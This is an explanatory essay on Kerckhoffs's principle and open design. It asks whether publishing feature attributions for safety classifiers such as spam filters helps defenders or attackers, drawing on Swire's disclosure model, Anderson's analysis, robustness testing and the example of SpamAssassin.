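# Kerckhoffs's principle and the publication of feature attributions for safety classifiers

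## Open design, safety classifiers and feature attributions

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a cryptographic system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key, which its users can change. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883 as advice to the French army. People working in computer security later widened it into a general practice called open design, in which engineers publish how a security mechanism works and do not rely on keeping the design secret. The opposite approach, obscurity, depends on attackers not knowing how a system works.

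Safety classifiers fit awkwardly into this tradition. A safety classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, malware scanner, phishing warning or hate-speech detector, that scores an input as harmful or harmless so that a service can block, flag or allow it. The people it blocks have a steady motive for evasion, which means changing a harmful input so that the classifier allows it but it still does harm. Researchers have general-purpose tools for computing feature attributions, which are numbers showing how much each part of an input raised or lowered the classifier's score. Both defenders and attackers can use these numbers to find where the classifier is weak. Whether disclosure helps defenders more depends on conditions that the slogan against "security by obscurity" leaves out, some of which Kerckhoffs had already written down.

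### Why the principle needs a key

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, and most famous, is that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy must be able to capture it without causing trouble. Here he meant the material part of the system, its tables, codebooks and machines, while the key stayed secret. The third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. The others concern strength in practice, use by telegraph, portability and ease of use.

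Kerckhoffs's argument was largely about how many people would have to hold the secret. If every commander carries the codebook, too many people have it, and the army may lose a copy in any engagement, even if all its clerks are loyal. He applied the requirement only to a method that would govern an army's correspondence for an unlimited time. He thought plenty of ingenious schemes would do for a brief exchange between a few people. He also wanted military schools to teach the method openly, partly because officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give keys away. This gives a second, independent argument for openness, which is that open study makes the defenders better at their job.

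Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential but also a deceptive advantage, one that an army would be wrong to count on through a long campaign. Once the enemy has worked out a key, they can read every further message sent under it until everyone has the new one. This delay is an example of repair time, the time between a weakness becoming known and the defender's fix reaching users.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon gave the principle its mathematical form. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂ and so on, one for each possible key. The sender picks key *i* and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM, and the receiver, who knows *i*, applies the inverse. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows all the transformations and the probability of each key, but not *i*. He thought this assumption was pessimistic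 and hence safe, but also realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

The same definition shows why the principle requires a key. If the family has only one member, an enemy who knows the system knows how to undo it and has exactly the same information as the receiver. All the secrecy comes from the other keys that the sender might have chosen. The advice to publish everything except the key is therefore meaningful only if the system has a key in a fairly strict sense, which is a small secret that is hard to infer from use and easy to replace once it leaks.

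Shannon did allow a looser definition of the key. If the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher the sender used, the choice of type can count as part of the key. By this definition any hidden design is a key, but usually a bad one, because the enemy may have only a few candidates to try and a leak forces the defender to build a new system.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT applied the rule to computers in a 1975 paper on protecting stored information. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the paper's design principles in *Principles*, for a university course on computer security. Their open-design rule is that the design should not be secret. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, and never on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and a sceptical user can check it before trusting it.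 Saltzer and Schroeder added that it is not realistic to keep a widely distributed system secret.

In a footnote they conceded that not everyone accepted the rule, especially people used to military security. Such people might agree that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance but still keep its design secret, because secrecy can make an attack harder and especially increase the attacker's risk of detection. This is the difference between relying on obscurity and using it as one layer among several. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw the same distinction in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They grant that if a team builds in every good protection it has and also declines to describe the system, attacks can become harder because attackers have more to work out first. They object to obscurity as the main protection, and add that the security community's preference for transparency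 has never required disclosing every detail.

One way to tell whether obscurity is an extra layer or the main protection is to ask what would happen if the design leaked. A defender who used obscurity as a layer would lose some time, but one who mainly relied on it would need a new system.

Hall and colleagues also point out that people start to game the measure behind a consequential decision once they know it, so full disclosure can make an AI system less useful for its purpose. They know of no good analogue in security. Publishing a cipher doesn't weaken its encryption, but a spam rule may catch less spam a week after it is published.

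### How a classifier reaches a score, and what an explanation returns

The simplest safety classifier is linear. The program first turns the input into features, which are numbers such as how often a word occurs. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds everything up:

score(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the features, w₁ to w_d are the weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The service flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless inputs but misses more harmful ones. A neural network computes its score through a much more complex calculation, but the service can still compare that score with a threshold.

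An attribution explains one such score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a vector, with one number per feature, that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction. Every method of this kind compares the input with a reference point called the baseline, which might be all zeros, the average input or a sample of training data. For a linear model and a baseline of zero, a feature's attribution is its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats as the natural local attribution.

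If the baseline is the average input, a feature's attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its weight times its distance from its average, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The choice of baseline affects what an explanation reveals. With a zero baseline, a feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero, so its weight stays hidden. With an average baseline, the same feature gets −wᵢE[xᵢ], so the list also carries information about missing features.

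Complicated classifiers have no weights that one can simply read off, and the methods differ in how they get around this.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. LIME generates variants of the input (for text, by leaving out words), runs the classifier on each, and fits a short linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting adds uncertainty of its own, so the coefficients are somewhat noisy.

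SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Write n for the number of features and v(S) for the score expected when only the features in the set S are known. The attribution of feature *i* is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave *i* out. In words: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, note how far the score moves when *i* comes in, and take the average. The attributions add up exactly to the gap between this input's score and the average score. They need not equal the effect of removing a feature, though. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the score only when two features occur together. Against a baseline with neither feature, each gets an attribution of 0.5, yet removing either of them takes away the whole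 1.

A gradient measures, for each feature, how fast the score would change if that feature changed slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, so that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the two. Computing gradients directly requires access to the model's internals, but LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP require only its outputs.

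A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that gets a different outcome, not a list of how much each feature contributed. This is useful advice for someone whose loan application was refused, but it comes close to telling someone whose malware was caught how to get it past the scanner.

Feature attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Attributions for a complicated classifier therefore vary in quality as evidence, for both the defender and the attacker. This problem disappears in a linear model with an agreed baseline, so the usefulness of an attribution is easiest to judge there.

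### Four features and a threshold

For example, a linear classifier might have b = 0, a zero baseline and a threshold of 1.6. An input has four features, whose weights multiplied by their values are 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 3.0, so the service flags the input.

An attacker who sees only scores needs five queries, because the four contributions and the constant b are all unknown. The full input returns 3.0, and versions that each lack one feature return 1.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8. Subtracting each of these from 3.0 gives the four contributions. An attacker who already knew that b was zero would need only four queries. A service that explains its score gives the attacker the same information in one query. For a classifier with d features, an attacker needs d + 1 queries using scores alone, so the explanation saves d queries.

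The defender also learns more from these numbers than from the label "flagged" alone. The first feature supplies two thirds of the score. Without it, the input scores 1.0 and passes. With it alone, the input scores 2.0 and is still flagged. The decision therefore depends on that one feature, and if a sender can drop it and still do harm, the classifier has no other way to catch the input. A defender who notices this can look for additional signals or retrain the model to spread the weight more evenly across features. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would also catch the altered input, but it would cause more false alarms.

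Whether the feature is removable depends on the harm and cannot be determined from the attribution. If the harmful purpose requires the feature, revealing the feature's weight weakens the defense much less than one would expect from the number 2.0.

In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) distinguish a model's users from its designers and from adversaries. They observe that users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways but with opposite intent. However, the attacker in the example can act on the list at once, whereas the defender has to find a better signal, then retrain, test and release the classifier. Until then, both know about the same weakness.

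### Marginal gain and the routes to an explanation

The worth of a disclosure is its marginal gain: how much better an attacker or defender does with the disclosed information than without it, all else equal. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, write this as

Δ_XAI = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures how well attack A succeeds, and higher values mean a more successful attack. The symbol *o* is the ordinary output, such as a label or a score, and *e* is the explanation. K is whatever else the attacker knows, and Q is the number of queries the attacker may send. Only *e* differs between the two terms. If anything else differed, the formula would not isolate the effect of the explanation.

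In the four-feature example, the marginal gain from an explanation depends heavily on Q. Here M is the attacker's chance of correctly naming the decisive feature. With one query and only a score, the attacker has to guess, so M is 0.25. The explanation raises M to 1, a marginal gain of 0.75. With five queries, the scores alone are enough to identify the feature, so the marginal gain from the same explanation is zero.

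Oksuz and colleagues wrote the formula for attacks that copy a model or expose private data, and they left evasion out of their survey. But the same subtraction applies whatever the attacker's aim, and it can also be applied to a defender. For a defender, the second term is usually large, because a team that owns the weights can compute every attribution in-house without publishing any. The team's gain from publication has to come from other people, such as outside reviewers who spot a weakness it missed. Many arguments for transparency seem to go wrong by crediting publication with the benefits of merely having the attributions.

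According to Oksuz and colleagues, many studies add an explanation while also changing the query strategy or the attacker's model, so their results don't show how much the explanation contributed to the attack's success. In one attack that infers whether a given record was in a model's training data, a variant without explanations also improved substantially on older methods.

How the attacker gets hold of an explanation matters as much as its content. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five acquisition paths:

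| Acquisition path | How the explanation reaches the attacker | What this means for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The attacker sends an input and the service returns an explanation of it | The operator can restrict the explanation or switch it off |
| Attacker-derived | The attacker works the explanation out from ordinary outputs or from a surrogate model | Switching off explanations leaves this path open |
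| Secondary disclosure | An explanation meant for someone else leaks, or its recipient passes it on | The report itself needs protection, and query limits do little |
| Privileged access | The attacker holds information that normally stays with the people who train or debug the model | The weak point is inside the organisation |
| Released global artifact | The owner publishes an explanation of the whole model, such as a simplified stand-in | Limits on queries no longer apply, and the exposure lasts |

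Attackers can derive feature attributions themselves, without anyone releasing them. This is the route most easily overlooked in debates about publication. An attacker can build a surrogate model, which is a copy of or stand-in for a classifier they cannot inspect, and compute attributions on it as often as they like. They can also run LIME directly against the real service, since LIME needs only inputs and outputs. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that keep part of their advantage even when the target offers no explanations. Withholding attributions therefore makes an attacker's work harder by an amount that may be large, if the service returns only labels and limits queries, or close to nothing.

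A company that keeps its classifier's weights secret may also reveal them gradually if it explains every decision in detail. Attackers who know what the features are also know the feature values of their own inputs, so in the example they can divide each attribution by the feature's value to get its weight. Oksuz and colleagues note that a single gradient query identifies all the weights of a linear model. For one small image classifier, 10 gradient queries were as useful for training a copy as 1,000 labels.

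### The fully informed attacker in robustness tests

Researchers who test classifiers against deliberate manipulation apply Kerckhoffs's principle as a rule in their experiments. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) tells anyone who proposes a defence to assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of how it works, citing both Kerckhoffs and Saltzer and Schroeder.

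One reason to assume that an attacker knows everything about a defence is that a defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse does not follow. Another is that other researchers have quickly broken most proposed defences. The designers had typically tested them against existing attacks, which were tuned to earlier defences, and concluded from the attacks' failure that the new defences were strong. Some defences, for example, disturb the gradients that common attacks follow. Those attacks fail, but the classifier's weak spots remain, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can find them another way.

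Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input qualifies. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the actual output with the expected one. These conditions amount to the definition of a key, and a classifier's weights meet both poorly, because replacing them means retraining and queries leak them. It is less clear whether some other part of a detector could serve as a key.

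The rule that a defence must be tested as if the attacker knows everything does not mean that every defence should be published. There is little reason to hide a defence that passes the test. A good cipher, for example, loses almost nothing by publication, because its security depends on the key. But when a classifier fails, as the four-feature one does at once, the test shows only that someone who knows its weights can defeat it. How well it works against senders who do not know them remains an open question of practical importance, and publishing the weights would give real attackers the knowledge assumed in the test.

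Carlini and colleagues write that a study's purpose should shape its method. They say that protecting a particular spam detector from people who cannot directly access the model calls for a very different evaluation from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. Shannon's reasoning is also limited by its purpose. He justified his assumption as a safe one for a designer to make, and a designer can plan for a leak without disclosing the system's details.

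If a classifier fails the test, its operator has a problem even if the weights stay private. The failure means that much of the classifier's protection depends on secrecy, and every answered query reduces that secrecy because attackers can learn about the classifier from its answers. A test with a fully informed attacker does not measure how quickly this happens compared with the time the defender needs to make repairs.

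## Swire's model of when disclosure helps security

Secrecy is more useful when it is lost slowly and the defender can renew it. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on privacy and encryption policy in the Clinton White House, built a general model of disclosure around this idea. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) begins with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while most military and intelligence experts still agree with the Second World War slogan that loose lips sink ships. Swire thinks each slogan is right under certain conditions, and most of the article is about those conditions.

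### Two questions and four situations

Swire asks two questions about any disclosure. One is how much it will help attackers, by tipping them off to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it will help the defence, by teaching defenders how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. If each answer can be low or high, there are four situations:

| Situation | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Policy that follows |
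|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | Publish |
| Military | High | Low | Keep it secret |
| Information sharing | High | High | Tell the defenders who need to know |
| Public domain | Low | Low | Secrecy achieves little |

According to Swire, people who favour open source software assume that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to others who need them. Secrecy becomes more useful when any of these assumptions fails. An army can identify its own people and order them to adopt a better defence, so it gains little by telling the world. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many independent users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with authority to make them all install a fix.

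Some safety classifiers fit that last description. If thousands of organisations each run their own copy of a spam filter, its developers can hardly warn them all without also warning spammers. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers is closer to an army, because it can change the classifier for every user at once without telling anyone outside. Publishing attributions therefore improves its defence only if outsiders notice something that its own staff missed.

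### What hiding is worth

Swire explains the value of hiding with the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may well fall in the first time, but one who survives will step around the pit on the next visit and may tell friends where it is. The owner can respond by digging more pits or moving them between visits. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the work, uses the example to identify five factors: how well the hidden defence works the first time, how many attacks there are, what attackers learn from each, whether they tell one another, and how often the defender changes the defence.

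The four-feature classifier described earlier gives a rough idea of how much each factor matters. Suppose an attacker can drop any one of the four features without spoiling the attack, but does not know which one the decision depends on. Keeping the weights secret then stops the first attempt three times in four, which would be useful protection against an attacker who had only one chance.

An attacker who can keep trying, with a different feature each time, has a 50% chance of succeeding within two attempts and is certain to succeed within four. Swire's examples of targets that are easy to attack repeatedly are firewalls, packaged software and encryption. By 2001 the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. A classifier that anyone can query at almost no cost is also easy to attack repeatedly.

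What the attacker learns depends on what the service returns. If it returns a verdict, the attacker finds out which of the four versions worked and can reuse it. If it returns nothing, the attacker can still send all four but won't know which one got through. Swire contrasts the pit, which is revealed when someone falls in, with a hidden camera, which can stay secret through many attacks unless its owner publishes the pictures. A classifier that blocks a message and gives the sender a reason is like the pit. One that flags an account for investigators without notifying the account's owner is more like the camera, although the owner may later guess what happened.

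Swire's 2004 article uses the letter L for this learning. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security writer Adam Shostack doubted that a defender could estimate L well. He warned that a defender who sets it too low, for example by assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out, will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that L was often hard to estimate and replied that surveillance seemed the one clear case. The difficulty is serious for classifiers, because an operator can easily think of an explanation as a courtesy to users and forget to count what attackers learn from it.

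When attackers communicate, they can all use a method that worked for one of them. Swire compares hackers to video game players, who post the way past a difficult level within hours of a game's release. But network security experts he interviewed told him that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script that someone else wrote and get stuck when one step fails. If this holds for people evading classifiers, a small change to the classifier may stop most of them, even though an expert would adapt quickly. Swire said he knew of no systematic research on how fast such knowledge spreads.

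The defender can counter all of this by changing the defence. If the operator retrains the four-feature classifier so that a different feature is decisive, the attacker's chance on the next attempt falls back to one in four. Swire recommends such changes when their marginal benefit exceeds their marginal cost, and prefers random ones because attackers cannot anticipate them. He also suggests shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy fails on another. These changes can introduce bugs and annoy legitimate users. Some classifiers are much easier to change than others. A maintainer can rewrite a spam rule in minutes, while retraining and testing a large model takes far longer.

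Swire also uses these factors to explain why keys work so well. Someone who steals Bob's key learns nothing that helps with Alice's, even though both use the same published cipher. The thief has to start again with each user, so each attack on a new user is a first attack. Classifiers have no key, and the loss of this separation between users is a large part of their disadvantage. A classifier usually applies the same weights to everyone, so whatever an attacker learns from one account works against all the others.

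In the 2004 article, Swire sums up the factors as the "uniqueness" of a defence, meaning how closely each attack resembles a first attack. A classifier that anyone can query easily has low uniqueness, so secrecy does little to protect it. Low uniqueness only affects how much the attacker gains from disclosure, so it does not by itself mean the operator should publish everything. Swire's draft covers a case in which the defenders have patched every hole they can and one flaw remains. Disclosing that flaw informs more attackers without suggesting any improvement. The same is true of a classifier with a known weakness that its operator has no idea how to train away.

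Swire's draft describes another benefit of openness, which he calls the accountability effect. Outsiders can check whether a system's owner is obeying the law, regardless of the effect on security. He also expects companies with market power and government agencies to hide more about their systems than is good for society. So even if an operator is right that attackers would exploit its attributions, it may have other reasons for withholding them.

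### Objections on the Full Disclosure list

On 31 August 2004, Swire posted the article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list where people discuss and publish software flaws they find. The replies were mostly critical.

One reader pointed out that nobody would write a safe's combination on its door. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) agreed that passwords and similar secrets should stay secret. He said that his discussion of encryption built on Kerckhoffs's assumption, and he was asking how far that assumption could be generalised beyond encryption.

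Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, made a more basic complaint in a reply to *New paper on Security and Obscurity*. Aitel (2004) called Swire's article "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit. He criticized an example in which a program has twelve ways in, eleven of them with traps that freeze the program for good. Swire had written that a hacker who had only one copy, and needed it to keep working, would find it too risky to experiment. Aitel thought this showed a lack of technical understanding, and that analogies from the physical world to computers did not work at all. He observed that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has broken into their computer.

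Swire answered that an attacker may not have continuous access to a program that runs on somebody else's system. He added that Aitel, by insisting that one can run a program as many times as one likes, had confirmed that the number of attacks was what mattered. In a reply to *First-time attacks and lawyer jokes*, Aitel (2004) said that he and Swire meant different things by "attack". He used it to mean analysing a program for weaknesses, normally on a machine that the analyst controls completely and can reset to any earlier state, rather than breaking into a live system. He conceded that web applications were one of the few cases in which researchers look for weaknesses in a program that they do not host.

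This exchange matters more for classifiers than it did for the software of 2004. A classifier that a company runs on its own servers falls under Aitel's exception, because the attacker has to study it by sending queries that the company can count, limit and examine. An attacker who builds a surrogate model is back in Aitel's normal case, with unlimited trials that the company never sees. An operator estimating how many attacks to expect should therefore count attacks on the hosted classifier separately from attacks on a surrogate. Limiting queries can slow down the building of a surrogate, but it doesn't limit trials on one that already exists. If the classifier's weights are released, the attacker doesn't need a surrogate.

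Aitel also objected that Swire had not defined an "effective" defence, and that nobody could test the claims. I don't think the article fully answers this. As Shostack noted, it rates the factors only as high or low, without numbers.

 The model works better as a list of things to find out than as a way of calculating an answer.

Barry Fitzgerald (2004), in a reply to *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, doubted that the two camps disagreed as much as Swire supposed. Fitzgerald pointed out that free software advocates ask for disclosure of programs that people receive, so someone who never distributes a program need not share its source code. Military secrecy mostly concerns things that only the military uses, so the two positions rarely conflict. Swire called this a thoughtful critique and said he would consider it further. By Fitzgerald's rule, people who install a filter on their own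 machines have a claim to see how it works, but not people whose messages pass through a company's private classifier. That excludes anyone the classifier blocks by mistake, who has an obvious interest in knowing why.

Swire (2004), *Physical-world analogies*, defends the comparison with physical security. Swire wrote that officials and managers have to decide every day what to keep secret, and that few have time to become experts. He also stressed that his factors favour openness far more often for networked computers than for physical defences. When he announced the final version in Swire (2005), *New paper on theory of disclosure for security and competitive reasons*, he said that many of the list's comments had been helpful.

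### When openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, argued mathematically in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under quite reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. The assumptions come from reliability growth theory, which describes how software improves as testers find and remove its bugs.

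A simplified calculation shows how the two effects can cancel. Suppose that after t hours of testing, a further hour turns up new flaws at a rate of K/t, where K is a constant. Now suppose that opening the system makes everyone's testing λ times as productive. The defenders' t hours count as λt, so the rate per unit of effort drops to K/(λt). But each of the attacker's hours now counts as λ hours, and the attacker finds flaws at a rate of

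λ × K/(λt) = K/t

which is the same as before.

This result holds under the standard assumptions, so an argument for or against openness in a particular case has to identify an assumption that fails there. Some readers took the result to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones, but Anderson (2005) calls this a misreading in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

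One assumption fails for feature attributions, because the team that owns the classifier has them whether or not it publishes them. Its testing is therefore already λ times as productive. While the attributions stay private, an attacker who cannot derive them finds flaws at a rate of K/(λt). If the team publishes them and outside reviewers multiply the defenders' total testing by μ, the attacker's rate becomes K/(μt). Publication then slows the attacker only if μ is greater than λ. For example, if attributions make an attacker five times as productive, outsiders must raise total defensive testing more than fivefold. The required increase is much smaller if attackers can already derive good attributions themselves, because publication then gives them little.

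The calculation also assumes that defenders remove each flaw they find. This is often reasonable for an ordinary bug but more doubtful for a classifier, since retraining may introduce new weaknesses.

### Obscurity against an attacker with limited skill

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic (2011) questions the assumption that the enemy knows the system. He observes that Shannon gave his attacker unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman replaced this with a realistic limit, and modern cryptography grew out of the change. Shannon also gave the attacker unlimited powers of logic and observation, and Pavlovic asks why a defender should not take account of limits on these too.

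In this view, security is a game in which neither side has complete information. In *Security By Obscurity*, the Slashdot contributor mikejuk summarises Pavlovic's advice as combining obscurity with reacting to attackers' probes. A defender who sees what attackers are trying can concentrate on that instead of preparing for every possible attack.

Obscurity can therefore be worth having even if attackers could eventually overcome it, provided that doing so takes effort or exposes them. It benefits a classifier's operator most when attackers must query the real service, because the operator can also learn from their queries. An explanation reduces both the effort and the exposure, since it gives attackers an analysis they might not have managed alone and lets them make fewer suspicious queries. Pavlovic's argument is weaker against attackers who work on a surrogate, and it depends on analysis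 remaining difficult.

### Disclosing some things, to some people, at some time

Swire's paradox is strongest if disclosure means revealing everything to everyone. David Byrden objected to that assumption in an email, which Farber (2004) forwarded to another mailing list in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. Byrden wrote that people who favour disclosure do not recommend disclosing every detail.

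Security researchers often take a middle course called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it and publishes the details later, ideally when a fix is available. Swire argues in a 2001 draft that there is usually time to prepare a patch before announcing the problem, because knowledge of an attack often spreads slowly. If it spread instantly, defenders would need a warning at once.

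*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on software flaws that were fully disclosed with attacks on flaws that went through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. In Swire's model, this is some evidence that full disclosure helps attackers a lot. It may still not have been worse overall, because publicity may also have pushed vendors and users to act sooner.

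Hall and colleagues ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They describe a broad, hard-won agreement among security specialists that transparency often protects a system better than secrecy, though opinions vary more on how to apply the principle in particular contexts. They also note that people game a measure once they know it, which suggests a limit to the analogy with software flaws. The details of an old flaw are mostly harmless to users who have installed the patch, but an attribution from a live classifier describes how it works today. An operator can follow coordinated disclosure for a particular weakness by retraining the classifier and then publishing what was wrong, but there is no corresponding moment at which explanations of current decisions become safe to publish.

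### Two discoveries in cryptography in 2026

Two recent cases show that the same kind of knowledge can call for different treatment. HAWK was a published digital signature scheme, designed to withstand quantum computers, and a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's September 2026 article *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

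This is close to Swire's open source situation. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so criminals could not use the attack to break into anything, while the designers and the standards body learned not to rely on the scheme. Repair took about a day because there were no users to move. Open design made the discovery possible but did not guarantee it, since experts had already studied HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. This also bears on Pavlovic's argument, because a defender who relies on attackers' limited reasoning ability has to keep checking how much that reasoning now costs.

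The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published in December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected. Both also moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

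Here attackers had much more to gain, because people were using the vulnerable systems and replacing them would take months or years. Defenders needed to know that they should move and which standards were safe, but not how the attacks worked. The companies treated the discovery as a case for information sharing by publishing the warning and sharing the rest privately. Swire had anticipated something similar in a footnote to his 2001 draft. He wrote that if mathematicians learned to factor very large numbers and weakened the RSA cipher, hiding would become more important again, because defenders would lack a fundamentally strong algorithm.

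Withholding the methods may not keep them secret for long. Two companies reached their results separately, so others might too, and they now know from the announcement that the search is worthwhile. Secrecy also makes it harder for independent cryptographers to check the claims, although Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a US briefing that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026).

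Operators of safety classifiers rarely have a replacement like the newer standards, which outsiders had already examined and everyone could adopt without learning what was wrong with the old system. Before deployment, however, a classifier is in a position similar to HAWK's. The team can show it and its attributions to outside reviewers when attackers have nothing yet to evade and changes are easiest to make. The benefit lasts only if the team acts on what the reviewers find. If the classifier is deployed with the same weaknesses, attackers who saw the attributions will have a head start in evading it.

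## SpamAssassin, a spam filter with public rules and scores

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter that organisations and individuals run on their own mail servers. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and anyone can read its code, its rules and each rule's score. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *What is the history of SpamAssassin?*, the first code went online on 20 April 2001. SpamAssassin is a good candidate for disclosure under Swire's factors because it has many independent users.

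### How the filter scores a message

Each rule tests for one thing, such as a phrase in the text or a sending machine on a blocklist. When a rule matches, the filter adds the rule's score to the message's total. Some scores are negative because the rule matches a sign of legitimate mail. The filter flags the message once the total reaches a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, the official documentation, calls this default quite aggressive and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider.

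SpamAssassin uses the linear classifier described earlier. Feature xᵢ is 1 if rule *i* matches and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the rule's score, and b is zero. With a baseline of zero, the attribution of each matching rule is its score, so no approximation such as LIME is needed. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, an automatic procedure tunes most of the scores to reduce both missed spam and false alarms, using a genetic algorithm in version 2 and a simple neural network in version 3.

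By default, the filter adds a line to the headers of every message it checks, flagged or not. The line gives the verdict, the total score, the threshold and the names of the rules that matched. Apache SpamAssassin's *What does X-Spam-Status mean ?* shows the line for a message that scored 21.6 against a threshold of 4.0, with the names of 15 rules. The default line leaves out the individual scores, but an administrator can add them. A flagged message also comes with a report that lists the points and a short description for each rule. SpamAssassin has published its own attributions for more than twenty years, since the default report in a very early public rules file, from version 1.5.0, already gave full details of the tests a message had matched.

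SpamAssassin's statistical component learns which words are typical of spam from the mail that a particular site or user receives, and by default each user has a separate database. A spammer who downloads SpamAssassin therefore gets every public rule but not the recipient's word counts. The message header shows only this component's rating of how spam-like the message is, unless an administrator chooses to include the most suspicious words.

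The header gives spammers very little, because the published rules and scores already reveal almost everything in it. It goes to the recipient, so a sender sees it only by mailing an account they can read, and they can get the same analysis by running their own copy of the filter as often as they like. The header does help defenders, since an administrator whose users are losing legitimate mail can see which rule is responsible and lower its score. Publishing scores in email headers is riskier when a filter's weights are secret, and similar scores became a vulnerability in Proofpoint, a commercial filter.

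### The project's case for public rules

The Apache SpamAssassin wiki page *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* concedes that publishing a rule alerts spammers, who may change their messages to avoid it, but says this is true only to a degree.

Their most general argument is that a rule that looks excellent to its author often turns out to have weaknesses when other people review it and test it on different mail. The benefit depends on who the reviewers are. The planning document *SpamAssassin Rules Project* says that most contributors wrote in English and most of the test mail was English, so the project was worse at developing and testing rules for other languages.

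The developers also say that many spammers don't follow the project's work, although the more technically skilled ones, especially phishing gangs, do. One rule matched a phrase from a chain letter that had been circulating since the 1990s. It was still catching mail after years in the public rule set, because people who send such letters tend to copy them word for word.

Many spammers also can't react quickly when they want to. Most of them use spamware (bulk-mailing software) that somebody else wrote. A rule that matches a quirk of that software keeps working until the vendor fixes the quirk, releases a new version and persuades customers to upgrade. The developers say this can take several months, and that many spammers keep using old versions for years. A few rules match ways of delivering mail that spammers can hardly give up. Revealing those rules does little harm because, as with the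 four-feature classifier, the harmful purpose requires the feature.

The page's last argument is that spammers can get round secret rules too, and the developers give an example from their own experience. Vipul's Razor is an open system in which users share fingerprints of known spam so that other people's filters can recognise it. Some time after its release, spam began to include material that would spoil such fingerprints. The SpamAssassin developers assumed that spammers were reacting to Razor and similar open systems. They later learned from the documentation for a piece of spamware that its feature for adding this material was aimed specifically at AOL, which had secretly built a similar system. Spammers had apparently worked out by trial and error how AOL's filter behaved.

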